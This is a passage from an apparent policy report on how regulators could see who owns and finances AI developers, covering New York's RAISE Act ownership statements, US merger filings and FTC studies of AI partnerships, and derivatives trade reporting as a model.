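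Smaller investors can have a lot of money in OpenAI without reaching the 5% threshold. A funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, which made 5% worth about $43 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion investment would have bought about 3.5%. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion (5.9%) but paid only $15 billion (1.8%) at first. Whether Amazon appears on the list may therefore depend on how much of the rest it has paid, and at what price.

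The duty to name former holders is harder to apply. Until the reorganisation, investors in OpenAI's business held rights to a limited share of future profits instead of ordinary shares. The act covers interests in a company's "predecessors" but does not explain how to express such rights as a percentage.

OpenAI may have to provide the longer list for only a short time. In June 2026 it said it had confidentially submitted an S-1, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and press reports put the listing in the first half of 2027. Once it lists, the 50% rule will apply, and no known shareholder has a stake close to that size.

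Anthropic shows how much the change can remove from a company's list of owners. If the act had applied in October 2026, when Anthropic was still private, its list would have included Amazon and Google. The seven co-founders held about 2% each on average, too little to appear individually. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that produced the current text, defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The founders set up a company together to hold a share carrying a majority of the votes, so the state might have counted them as one owner.

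Anthropic's list of former holders would have included the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose group owned nearly 8% until its bankruptcy managers began selling in 2024. The list would probably have left out the buyers, who split the stake among themselves, and the investment funds that backed Anthropic later. For example, Singapore's state-owned fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable, but a 5% stake in Anthropic was worth about $48 billion at the company's last private valuation.

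Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the act takes effect, so it will file under the 50% rule, and its list of owners will not include Amazon or Google. The list will be empty if "interest" means a share of the company's value, but Anthropic will have to name the founders' company if "interest" means votes.

Federal filings currently show how much of Anthropic its largest investors own, because its prospectus gave Amazon's and Google's percentages. Lawmakers may have reasoned that such filings already show who owns a listed company, but the tables of large shareholders that listed companies publish each year have to cover only voting shares. Anthropic could therefore stop publishing Amazon's and Google's percentages, and New York's 50% rule will not require it to report them to the state.

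Google's list of owners will be short and nearly useless. It will name Alphabet, its publicly traded parent, and perhaps a holding company in between. A subsidiary is "closely held", and the act does not say which rule takes priority when a subsidiary's parent is publicly traded, but Alphabet owns all of Google under either rule.

The list would be more informative if New York looked through Alphabet to its shareholders and counted votes. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about half the votes but a much smaller share of the company's value. They would appear only if the state treated them as acting in concert. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone has about 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, and whether the list names him would depend on a single definition from the state.

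### Checks, penalties and public access in New York

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. A new 5% holder would presumably count, but the act sets no deadline for reporting one.

An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the statements. The act makes it an offence to submit false information but does not tell the office how to check them. The governor announced the office's first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although other staff in the department were already working on the act. Companies House has to deal with millions of companies, but this office will cover only a handful of AI developers, so a few officials could compare their statements with court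 papers, federal filings and press reports.

The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to transmit a required document, which could include the ownership statement. A state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

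The act does not settle whether the public will see the owners' names. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The act does not require the office to publish anything else in the statements, though an optimistic reader could infer that it may.

People could also request the statements under New York's Freedom of Information Law, which opens state records unless an exemption applies. The RAISE Act specifically exempts incident reports and assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, but it does not mention ownership statements in those exemptions. By contrast, the state's law on LLCs closes its register to the public, and only law enforcement can use it, according to slides from the NYS Department of State (2025). The legislature evidently knew how to keep owners' names secret and did not do so in the RAISE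 Act, which favours disclosure. A developer could still object that publication would harm its competitive position or invade an owner's privacy, both general grounds for refusing a request.

The office could resolve this itself, because it can issue rules and add reporting or publication requirements. It could define "interest", ask for voting and economic stakes separately, and publish both. California's law gives its agency no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm also warns that the federal government may challenge New York's law, since President Trump has ordered agencies to oppose state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

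### What an owner list leaves out

Even an accurate public list can mislead readers about an investor's stake if it omits the right to acquire more shares. If Amazon converted all its notes, for example, it would own about 23.8% of Anthropic instead of less than 15%. US stake filings count voting shares that an investor can obtain within 60 days, so they would leave out notes that convert into non-voting shares. New York's act does not specify whether to count such rights. OpenAI's foundation has a similar right to additional shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

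A percentage is also a poor guide to who controls the board. OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors of the business, but New York's list has to show only the foundation's stake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board although it has no financial stake in the company. Britain's register is better in this respect because it covers anyone who can appoint or remove most of the directors, but it generally leaves out investors whose only power is to veto certain decisions, such as a sale of the company or a new issue of shares. Investors in start-ups often negotiate such vetoes.

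Suppliers and distributors can influence an AI developer without owning shares in it. Amazon and Google handle a large part of Anthropic's sales, and Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to compute, as Business Standard reports. An owner list would show both companies because they are also large shareholders, but it would not show how much of Anthropic's business depends on them. It would also omit a cloud company that owned no shares but had an exclusive right to supply a developer or sell its models.

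Lenders are missing for the same reason. The investors who bought Hyperion's bonds have far more money in the project than its shareholders do, but a lender becomes an owner only if the borrower defaults and the lender takes over the shares or assets.

Even when a register names a fund, it may not show whose money the fund invests. Suppose a fund owns 20% of an AI developer, and a foreign government has supplied a fifth of the fund's money. The government's indirect share is 4%, which is below New York's threshold even if officials count ownership through the fund. There is good reason for a register to name the fund's manager, who typically decides how to vote the shares, but anyone studying who will profit from AI also needs to know about the investors.

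New York's $500 million revenue threshold excludes some valuable young companies. Investors valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product to sell. It would not have to report its owners, however large a model it trained. An investor's revenue counts towards the threshold only if the investor controls the start-up or the two are under common control, so Google's or Nvidia's revenue would not count if it held only a large minority stake.

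The RAISE Act also applies only to companies that train models. It does not cover companies that only host or license other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. A neocloud could therefore own hundreds of thousands of chips, and a special-purpose vehicle could own the building that houses them, without either reporting any shareholders to New York.

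## Merger notification and compelled antitrust studies

An ownership register can show that Amazon holds shares in Anthropic, but not what else Amazon got from the deal, such as a share of revenue or a promise to buy Amazon's computing. US competition law lets officials find this out through merger filings and compelled studies.

### What triggers a US merger filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires both sides of a large deal to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait, generally for 30 days. In that time, officials either let the deal proceed or demand more documents in a "second request", which extends the wait. Companies that fail to file, or leave out required information, risk fines of more than $50,000 a day, according to Davis Polk's *Parties Sue FTC Seeking To Enjoin Implementation Of New HSR Rules* (2025).

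In 2026, a deal must be worth more than $133.9 million to require a merger filing. Above $535.5 million, the companies' size does not matter. Between those two figures, one company must generally have assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The $133.9 million threshold started at $50 million, and the FTC adjusts it every year in line with gross national product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

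The act also applies only to purchases of assets, voting shares, and controlling stakes in partnerships and limited liability companies. It exempts bonds and other debt that carries no votes, according to the statute's text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 18a*. Non-voting shares are not covered either. An investor can also buy up to 10% of a company's voting shares without filing if it does so "solely for the purpose of investment".

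These exemptions suit a law aimed at takeovers, but they exclude much of the money invested in AI developers. Amazon's notes from Anthropic are debt that converts into non-voting shares. On an ordinary reading of the act, Amazon could go from lender to owner of almost a quarter of Anthropic without having to file at either stage.

### What the filing contains and who sees it

Companies must use the standard form to report basic facts about themselves and the structure of the deal, financial data, and any areas where they compete. They must also attach documents about the strategic reasons for the deal. An outside researcher would probably learn most from these attachments, because executives often want to see market share estimates when deciding whether to buy a company.

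Outside researchers ordinarily cannot see merger filings, because the law that keeps them secret also exempts them from freedom of information requests, as the FTC's *Formal Interpretation No. 10* explains. The agencies announce some deals when they end the waiting period early. Otherwise they will not confirm that a filing exists, as an official at the FTC (2018) told someone who asked. This secrecy makes sense because the companies may not have announced the deal and may never complete it, and a leak could move share prices or help a competitor.

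The rule also keeps filings from other enforcers. In 1984 four state attorneys general asked to see the filings on Texaco's purchase of Getty Oil, and the FTC concluded that it had no authority to share them (OpenJurist's *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission*). An appeals court sided with the FTC the following year. Washington and Colorado now require certain companies to send a copy of their federal filing to the state attorney general, under laws in force since the summer of 2025. A&O Shearman's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026) calls these laws "mini-HSR" regimes.

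### The longer form that a court struck down

In October 2024 the FTC unanimously adopted a much longer merger notification form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. Companies had to explain why they wanted the deal and how their products and supply chains overlapped. They also had to identify officers, directors, certain minority investors and their biggest customers, according to Steptoe's *Update On New HSR Rule* (2025). Several of these facts are missing from public data on AI companies, though only the agencies would have received them.

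A federal court in Texas struck the form down on 12 February 2026, after the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. By then the agencies had reviewed more than 3,000 filings on it, according to the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). The court found that the FTC had not linked any illegal merger that officials missed to a flaw in the old form. It also noted that the FTC investigates only 8% of reported mergers, so the other 92% of filers would pay more for no corresponding benefit (Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*).

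The FTC appealed, but in May 2026 the appeals court paused the case until 31 December so that the agencies could write a replacement rule. The agencies expected to propose one by the end of the year, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). In the meantime, companies file on the old form, though they may choose to file the longer one.

The court's 8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a screening form is meant to pick out a few harmful deals from many harmless ones, and most companies that fill it in will always get nothing in return. Those companies still bear a cost, and there are far more of them than Congress expected. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that legislators had planned for about 150 filings a year and that the agencies often receive more than 150 a month (Becker's Hospital Review's *Chamber of Commerce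 sues FTC over 'unlawful' premerger changes*).

Hedger (2026), in *HSR Comments of NetChoice on Docket ID FTC 2026 0298 0001*, written for a trade association of internet companies, argued that officials should ask about artificial intelligence only when they need to, through second requests, voluntary letters or narrowly targeted supplements. That would be cheaper and might be enough for judging individual mergers. But it would be much less useful for measuring concentration, because officials would have detailed data only on the deals they already found suspicious.

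### What companies do when they need not file

A change in the law in 2001 made it possible to study what merger filings achieve. Congress raised the main filing threshold from $15 million to $50 million, starting in February. Companies reported 4,926 deals in the 2000 fiscal year and 1,187 in 2002. Part of the drop came from the end of the dot-com merger boom, so the totals alone do not measure the effect of the new threshold.

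In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Thomas Wollmann separated the effect of the new threshold from that of the end of the boom. He compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that needed a filing both before and after the change. The end of the boom should have affected both groups, whereas the new threshold affected only the newly exempt deals. Within each group, he distinguished mergers between companies in the same industry from other mergers. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers between competitors did not rise comparably among the deals that companies still had to report.

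This is good evidence that companies respond to the threshold, since regulators are most likely to challenge mergers between competitors. But the study uses industry codes to identify competitors, and two companies that share a code may not compete. It also does not show that customers were worse off. Wollmann examined that question in a later paper on kidney-dialysis clinics, which compete locally and whose quality can be measured by patients' health. When a purchase threatened to create a local monopoly, the FTC usually intervened if the buyer had to report it and almost never did if the deal was exempt. Patients at clinics bought in exempt deals of this kind were hospitalized more often.

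Companies can also adjust a deal to fit under the threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40% more deals just below it than the overall pattern of deal values would predict. The contract terms of these deals tended to give the parties more freedom to assign a low value. Afterwards, the profit margins and prices of the buyers and their competitors went up. The threshold changes every year, so the lower value of some companies would not by itself explain why deals cluster just below it.

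Some companies make acquisitions to stop a product rather than sell it. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied drug companies in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) and estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions had this purpose. These acquisitions were unusually common just below the merger notification threshold.

For technology companies, the best evidence is a study the FTC published in 2021. The agency had ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list acquisitions from 2010 to 2019 that they had not reported under the HSR Act, and it found 616. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a later FTC staff report, summarises the results. About 65% of the deals were worth between $1 million and $25 million, so even a return to the $50 million threshold would have left most of them unreported.

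Another 94 of the 616 deals were above the threshold, but the companies did not have to file because the deal was exempt or did not meet one of the other tests. Nine more would have crossed the threshold if the buyers had counted deferred or conditional payments. In more than three-quarters of the 616 deals, founders and key employees agreed not to compete with the buyer. The study shows that an authority relying on merger filings would have missed hundreds of purchases by five closely watched companies, though it does not show how many of the deals harmed competition.

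### AI deals built as licences, hires and non-voting stakes

The most valuable AI start-ups cost far more than the filing threshold of $133.9 million, so the form of a deal matters more than its price. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had built a chatbot, and made Inflection's chief executive the head of Microsoft AI. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models. Amazon made a similar arrangement with the start-up Adept that June. In August Google hired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion, more than 20 times the filing threshold at the time.

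All three start-ups continued to exist, and formally nobody had bought them. Hiring a person does not count as acquiring an asset under the HSR Act. Taking a non-exclusive licence normally does not either, because the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others. In practice, a start-up that has lost its leading researchers may not be able to make much use of those rights.

Meta used non-voting shares instead. In June 2025 it invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. A voting stake of that size would have required a filing unless an exemption applied.

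FTC officials have raised concerns that companies choose such hiring deals to avoid filing, and that they use them to remove young competitors, according to a February 2026 article on Mondaq. In their March 2026 request for comments, the FTC and the Justice Department described an increase in unreported deals that "have the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". They were also worried about convertible securities. A company may have to file when it converts these into voting shares, but by then the competitor may already be gone. The agencies asked whether the rules should cover hiring deals and non-exclusive licences.

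The agencies can investigate a deal that was not filed at any time and sue to undo it, and the press covered these deals publicly. But without a filing, the agencies lose the waiting period and the documents the filing would have included. Deals that move staff are also hard to undo, because nobody could have stopped those employees from leaving anyway.

A merger authority with broader definitions can review such deals, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has shown. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of Inflection's technology amounted to a merger within its powers, and then cleared it. The CMA also examined Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's British business was too small to give it jurisdiction, and the Google case because it found that Google had not gained material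 influence. The CMA published summaries of its reasoning, which gave the public information that a confidential US filing would not have.

### Europe's duty on large platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) solves the threshold problem for a few very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The first gatekeepers, which the European Commission named in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any plan to merge with or acquire a company that provides digital services or enables the collection of data. This duty applies whatever the price of the deal, and even if no European merger authority has to approve it.

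The gatekeeper must describe the companies, their turnover and fields of activity, the value of the deal and the reasons for it. The Commission passes the information to national authorities and publishes a list of the acquisitions every year, so outsiders learn that a deal exists but not its detailed terms. A similar US rule would have put the 616 deals the FTC studied on record as they happened instead of years later.

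The DMA does not cover everything that the HSR Act misses. It uses the EU's legal definition of a merger, which requires a lasting change of control, so a stake like Amazon's in Anthropic would probably not qualify, though a hiring deal might. The Commission concluded that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection met the definition because it transferred all the assets the start-up needed to compete. But the duty to report deals only gives the Commission information and does not let it block them. Seven EU countries had asked it to review the Inflection deal, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. The list of gatekeepers is also short, and it did not include Nvidia, which has invested in many of its own customers.

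### The FTC's study of three AI partnerships

If a deal needs no filing, an authority that wants the contract has to ask for it. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order a company to answer questions about its business, even when nobody suspects it of breaking the law. In January 2024, the commission voted 3–0 to use this power to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The five companies had 45 days to respond, according to the FTC.

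The orders required much more information than a merger form does. The FTC asked for every agreement, including side letters, and each company's reasons for the deal. It asked how far the investor could influence the developer's prices, products and staffing, and when the two companies met. The companies also had to provide senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition, the managers' documents since January 2022 about exclusivity, privileged access and restrictions on either side, and anything the companies had given to other governments.

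The companies sent material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025. This is what it added on the main terms:

| Term | What staff reported | What the public still could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic; OpenAI's profit payments to Microsoft were reportedly capped at $92 billion | The nature of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI |
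| Revenue | More than one partnership gave the cloud company a share of the developer's revenue | Which ones, and how they calculated it |
| Spending | Developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud | Exact amounts, beyond those in the press |
| Control | At least one cloud company had a right to be consulted, and at least one got advance notice of important decisions | Which company, and which decisions |
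| Exclusivity | At least one developer could not release a model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it | Which developer |
| Discounts | Some were much larger than the cloud companies' advertised discounts | The percentages |

The dollar amounts in the report's two tables come from public reporting. The tables list investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. They give OpenAI's spending commitments as "billions" and Anthropic's as at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. The FTC presumably had the exact figures in the contracts, but the law required it to combine or anonymise confidential commercial information. With only three partnerships in the study, almost any precise number would have identified the company.

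Internal documents were the study's most valuable evidence. One cloud company had said publicly that its investment in a developer and that developer's spending commitment were separate deals, but documents from more than one company suggested that the companies saw the two as linked. A large cloud commitment came first in one list of reasons for a partnership. Another company reasoned that the commitment carried little risk because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Such deals are a form of the circular financing that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve described.

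The documents also showed what the investors learned from their partners. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner had and how the partner's revenue changed each week. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. This information could give a company an advantage over cloud providers without such a partner, but none of it would appear in a register of shareholders.

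Redactions cover company names, percentages and whole sentences throughout the report. It often uses the phrase "at least one", and a reader usually cannot tell whether a term applied to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. While the FTC holds the original documents, nobody outside the agency may examine certain compelled material without the company's consent, though Congress can obtain it (GovInfo's *Title 15 § 57b–2*).

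### The commissioners' disagreement

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to Section 5, which describes "areas to watch". It covers whether the partnerships might limit other developers' access to computing and talent, make it harder for developers to change cloud providers, and give investors sensitive information. Khan said in the FTC's announcement that the partnerships could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

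Ferguson (2025), who became chair a few days later, called this speculation in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He argued that three partnerships studied in less than a year could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and that readers should skip the section or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". He supported publishing the rest because the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. Holyoak (2025) agreed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She said the report relied on "snapshots" but valued its detail, and suggested that a future study examine whether such contracts restrict free speech.

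Ferguson was right about the limits, and the staff had said much the same, writing that measuring the effect on competition would require information from other companies and was beyond the report's scope. In *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought these qualifications limited the report's value as a basis for enforcement. But Section 5 also contains some of the best evidence. It quotes a cloud company's internal complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. In another document, from 2023, a cloud company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

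### How quickly the study went out of date

The FTC took just under a year from sending the orders to publishing the report, compared with 19 months for its study of the 616 acquisitions. Even so, the partnerships changed faster than the FTC could describe them. Amazon made $4 billion of its $8 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024, after the companies had stopped sending documents. On 21 January 2025, four days after publication, Microsoft announced that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive provider of new computing capacity and had only a right of first refusal. By the time of Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the company's commitment to Amazon had grown from at least $4 billion to at least $110 billion.

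The FTC could have sent new orders each year to keep the answers current, but the agency, under a new chair with different priorities, would have had to decide to do so each time.

Staff chose only the three largest partnerships so that they could work quickly. They left out Oracle, CoreWeave, Nvidia and Meta, as well as Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral. Agencies also have a procedural reason to keep such studies small, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires them to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more companies. Five companies were enough to show how these contracts work, but too few to calculate what share of AI computing is covered by exclusive deals.

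FTC staff listed further questions in a blog post, including how cloud companies share information between their investment teams and their own AI developers, and whether they steer customers towards their own models. The FTC would need to issue another set of orders to answer these questions.

### The Line of Business programme

Section 6(b) lets the FTC demand annual reports as well as special ones, and in the 1970s the agency tried to use that power to measure competition across American manufacturing. Large companies had bought businesses in many unrelated industries during the previous decade, and their accounts combined the results. Economists studying whether concentrated industries were more profitable could not find out what a conglomerate earned in each industry. Anyone trying to separate Google's AI research from its other uses of chips now has a similar problem.

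The FTC's solution was the Line of Business programme, which required about 450 of the largest manufacturers to divide their sales, costs, profits and assets among roughly 260 manufacturing industries that the FTC had defined. Companies also had to report their advertising and research spending in each industry. The common categories were the main advantage over published accounts. Accounting rules introduced in 1976 required listed companies to report results for separate parts of their business, but each company defined those parts itself, so the figures were hard to compare.

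Many companies refused to comply and went to court. They argued that the FTC lacked the authority, that the categories did not match their internal records, that dividing up the accounts would cost too much, and that their figures might leak. A federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The litigation delayed the data for years, and the FTC did not publish the results for 1973 until 1979.

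The FTC published only industry totals and kept individual reports secret to protect the companies. Economists could work with the individual reports inside the agency if they accepted its confidentiality rules, and officials checked their results before publication. Some of the findings challenged earlier research. Economists had often found that concentrated industries earned higher profits, and many took this as a sign of weak competition. David Ravenscraft examined some 3,000 lines of business for 1975 and found that profits rose with a business's own market share. After he accounted for market share, industry concentration was no longer associated with higher profits. Large businesses may have been more efficient, or each may have had some market power of its own, but he could not fully separate these explanations with the data.

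Repeated collection also changed the findings. Richard Schmalensee used only the 1975 data in *Do Markets Differ Much?* (1985) and found that differences between industries explained about a fifth of the variation in profit rates. Richard Rumelt used four years of data in *How Much Does Industry Matter?* (1991) to separate lasting differences from temporary ones. He found that lasting differences between industries explained only about 8% of the variation, while lasting differences between individual businesses explained about 46%. A single year's data could not have separated lasting from temporary differences, and the FTC's study of AI partnerships has the same weakness.

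The programme also produced unusually good evidence on mergers. Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer, who had been the FTC's chief economist when the programme was starting, matched its data with a history of nearly 6,000 acquisitions. In *Mergers, Sell-Offs, and Economic Efficiency* (1987), they found that acquired businesses tended to become less profitable, and that the buyers later sold about a third of them.

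Critics doubted that the profit figures were meaningful. A company with one headquarters and ten lines of business must decide how to divide the cost of the headquarters among them, and when one line supplies another, the company sets the price. The accounting scholar George Benston argued that such choices made the data unfit for studying competition. Scherer and other economists who had worked with the figures replied that the errors were too small to explain their results. The same difficulty would arise if the FTC asked Google what its AI laboratory pays for chips, since Google sets that price. A count of the chips would be easier to verify than a profit figure.

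The FTC collected no data for any year after 1977 and formally ended the programme in the 1980s. Companies had complained throughout about the cost, and the Reagan administration wanted to reduce government paperwork for businesses. Delays in publishing the data had also weakened the case for continuing, because enforcement officials had little use for old figures. The last report, covering 1977, came out in 1985.

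## How regulators collect data on private financial contracts

The Line of Business programme collected one report a year from each company. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators built a system that collects individual derivatives contracts, usually within a day or so of signing. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a borrower defaults. Before the crisis, two companies could sign almost any derivative without telling a regulator. AI developers and their suppliers can do much the same with compute commitments today.

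The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 showed how much confusion this could cause. Many investors held contracts that would pay them if Lehman defaulted, and some estimates of the total due were as high as $400 billion. Once the parties had offset what they owed one another, only about $5.2 billion changed hands. Nobody could have calculated that figure from a single company's accounts, because it depended on how thousands of contracts cancelled out.

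### From contract to repository

In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that companies should report all privately negotiated derivatives to trade repositories, firms that collect and store contract data for regulators. Suppose a German bank and a Dutch pension fund agree to exchange interest payments on €100 million for ten years. Each already has a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code unique to it worldwide. Names alone would not reliably identify them, because a bank may trade through dozens of subsidiaries and spell their names in several ways.

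The parties also give the contract its own number, which both must use. Without this number, a supervisor who received two reports of a €100 million swap might count €200 million. Each side then reports the terms to a repository by the end of the next business day. The repository rejects reports with missing or impossible entries, looks for the other side's report with the same number (pairing), and compares the terms (matching). It passes the results to the authorities. The parties must also report later changes, and financial firms must update the contract's value daily.

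The identifier comes with public data on each entity's parent company. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a paper from the derivatives industry's trade body, ISDA, points out that regulators can use these data to add up a group's contracts. But "parent" here means the company that consolidates the entity in its accounts. Meta does not consolidate the joint venture that owns its Hyperion campus, so these data would not connect the venture to Meta.

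### Reporting by one side or both

EU law generally requires both parties to report, although since 2020 a bank has reported on behalf of its smaller non-financial customers. In the United States only one party reports, usually the dealer. One-sided reporting halves the number of reports and spares most customers the expense, but a supervisor cannot catch a dealer's mistake by comparing its report with the customer's. US rules instead require dealers to check their records against the repository's every 30 days.

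Requiring both sides of a contract to report it is a weaker check if one party files both reports. EU rules allow a company to delegate its reporting to someone else, including the bank on the other side of the contract. If the bank files both reports, they will match even if both are wrong.

The US system started badly. In 2012 a JPMorgan trader whom the press called the "London Whale" lost the bank about $6 billion on enormous derivatives positions. The next year Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees most US swaps, said that staff could not find the London Whale in the new data. In 2023 the CFTC fined Goldman Sachs $30 million, partly for errors in its swap reports.

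Europe's data are more complete but still have many errors. In early 2021, seven years after reporting began, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the repositories, found that about 47% of open derivatives had no matching report from the other party, according to A-Team Insight. Companies filed about 7% of daily reports late. ESMA also estimated that on a typical day in 2020, between 3.2 and 3.7 million open contracts had not been reported.

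In April 2024 the EU introduced a common file format and stricter definitions. At first the repositories rejected nearly a quarter of reports, and some records went missing, according to WatersTechnology's *Regis-TR and the Emir Refit blame game*. The data then improved quickly, and the share of individual trades reported by only one side fell from 34% in May 2024 to 20.5% that December (Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*).

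By the end of 2025 that share was about 10% to 12%, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). About a tenth of contracts still had no valuation. ESMA and national regulators had followed up 228 specific problems with 86 companies, and a year later the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems. Fines probably had little to do with this, since the EU's national regulators imposed only two penalties for misreporting derivatives in 2024, including one fine of €90,000.

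The volume of data makes errors hard to find. According to ESMA's figures for 2025, 184,000 parties reported 13.8 billion events, such as new contracts, changes and valuations. On average, about 36 million positions were open, according to the same figures. Banks have long complained that they must report the same trade under several laws. In 2025 ESMA consulted on removing the duplication, possibly by having companies report each transaction only once.

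### What supervisors learned from the data

Supervisors can use these data to simulate a crisis. When a derivative loses value, the losing party must usually hand over cash or securities, known as margin. *Simulating Liquidity Stress in the Derivatives Market* (2019), by Marco Bardoscia and colleagues at the Bank of England, used contracts from a repository to calculate the margin each company would owe after a severe market shock, and compared it with the company's cash and other liquid assets. A company that runs short may fail to pay the next one, so the paper also traced the shortfalls from company to company. The total shortfall was small compared with what companies borrow every day in short-term markets.

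A similar study of investment funds had a more worrying result. In *The impact of derivatives collateralisation on liquidity risk* (2022), Audrius Jukonis, Elisa Letizia and Linda Rousová estimated that, depending on the shock, 13% to 33% of euro area funds with large derivatives positions might not have enough liquid assets to meet margin calls. Neither study could have been done from published accounts, because they don't show who would owe what to whom when prices move.

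Supervisors also use the data during crises. ESMA reports that some national regulators checked energy derivatives almost daily in 2022 and 2023, when gas prices were extremely volatile. The European Central Bank uses the data to look for concentrated risks, but it still finds that errors limit its analysis.

### Archegos

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 tested whether anyone was looking at the right data. Archegos managed Bill Hwang's fortune and held most of its positions through total return swaps, cash-settled derivatives that let it bet on shares without owning them. The bank on the other side of a swap normally buys the shares itself so that it does not lose money when they rise. If the bank asks for 20% up front, a client with $100 million can bet on $500 million of shares.

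Archegos made similar bets with several banks, each of which saw only its own contracts. The bets were large enough to push up the prices of the shares it was betting on, which increased the value of its positions and let it borrow more. When the prices fell, Archegos could not pay, and the banks rushed to sell the shares they held. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and $2.9 billion at Nomura.

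Archegos did not have to disclose its stakes because the banks owned the shares. It also did not have to report its overall position to US regulators, because it was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money. The swaps were missing from US data too. Swaps on a single company's shares fall under the SEC rather than the CFTC, and Clarus' *Archegos, Trade Repositories and Initial Margin* notes that the SEC's repositories were still not running nine years after the CFTC's started. Reporting began in November 2021, more than seven months after the collapse.

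Europe did have some of the data. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) found hundreds of Archegos's trades in reports from eight EU companies in six banking groups. Archegos's swap positions with them grew by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. A week before the default, the EU reports alone showed a position in one company worth more than 3% of that company's freely traded shares.

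ESMA did this analysis after the event, so it shows only that a supervisor could have seen the danger. The EU data were also incomplete. Most of the swaps in them had been with British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU system at the end of 2020 because of Brexit. A supervisor looking at the raw total would have seen Archegos's positions appear to shrink just before they grew sharply.

More data would not have solved every problem. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024 after hearing that his firm had lied to banks about its portfolio. The banks could have demanded more margin without data from a repository, and some of them managed the risk badly. But unless it knew Archegos's positions at other banks, even a careful bank could not have charged enough for the risk that everyone would sell at once.

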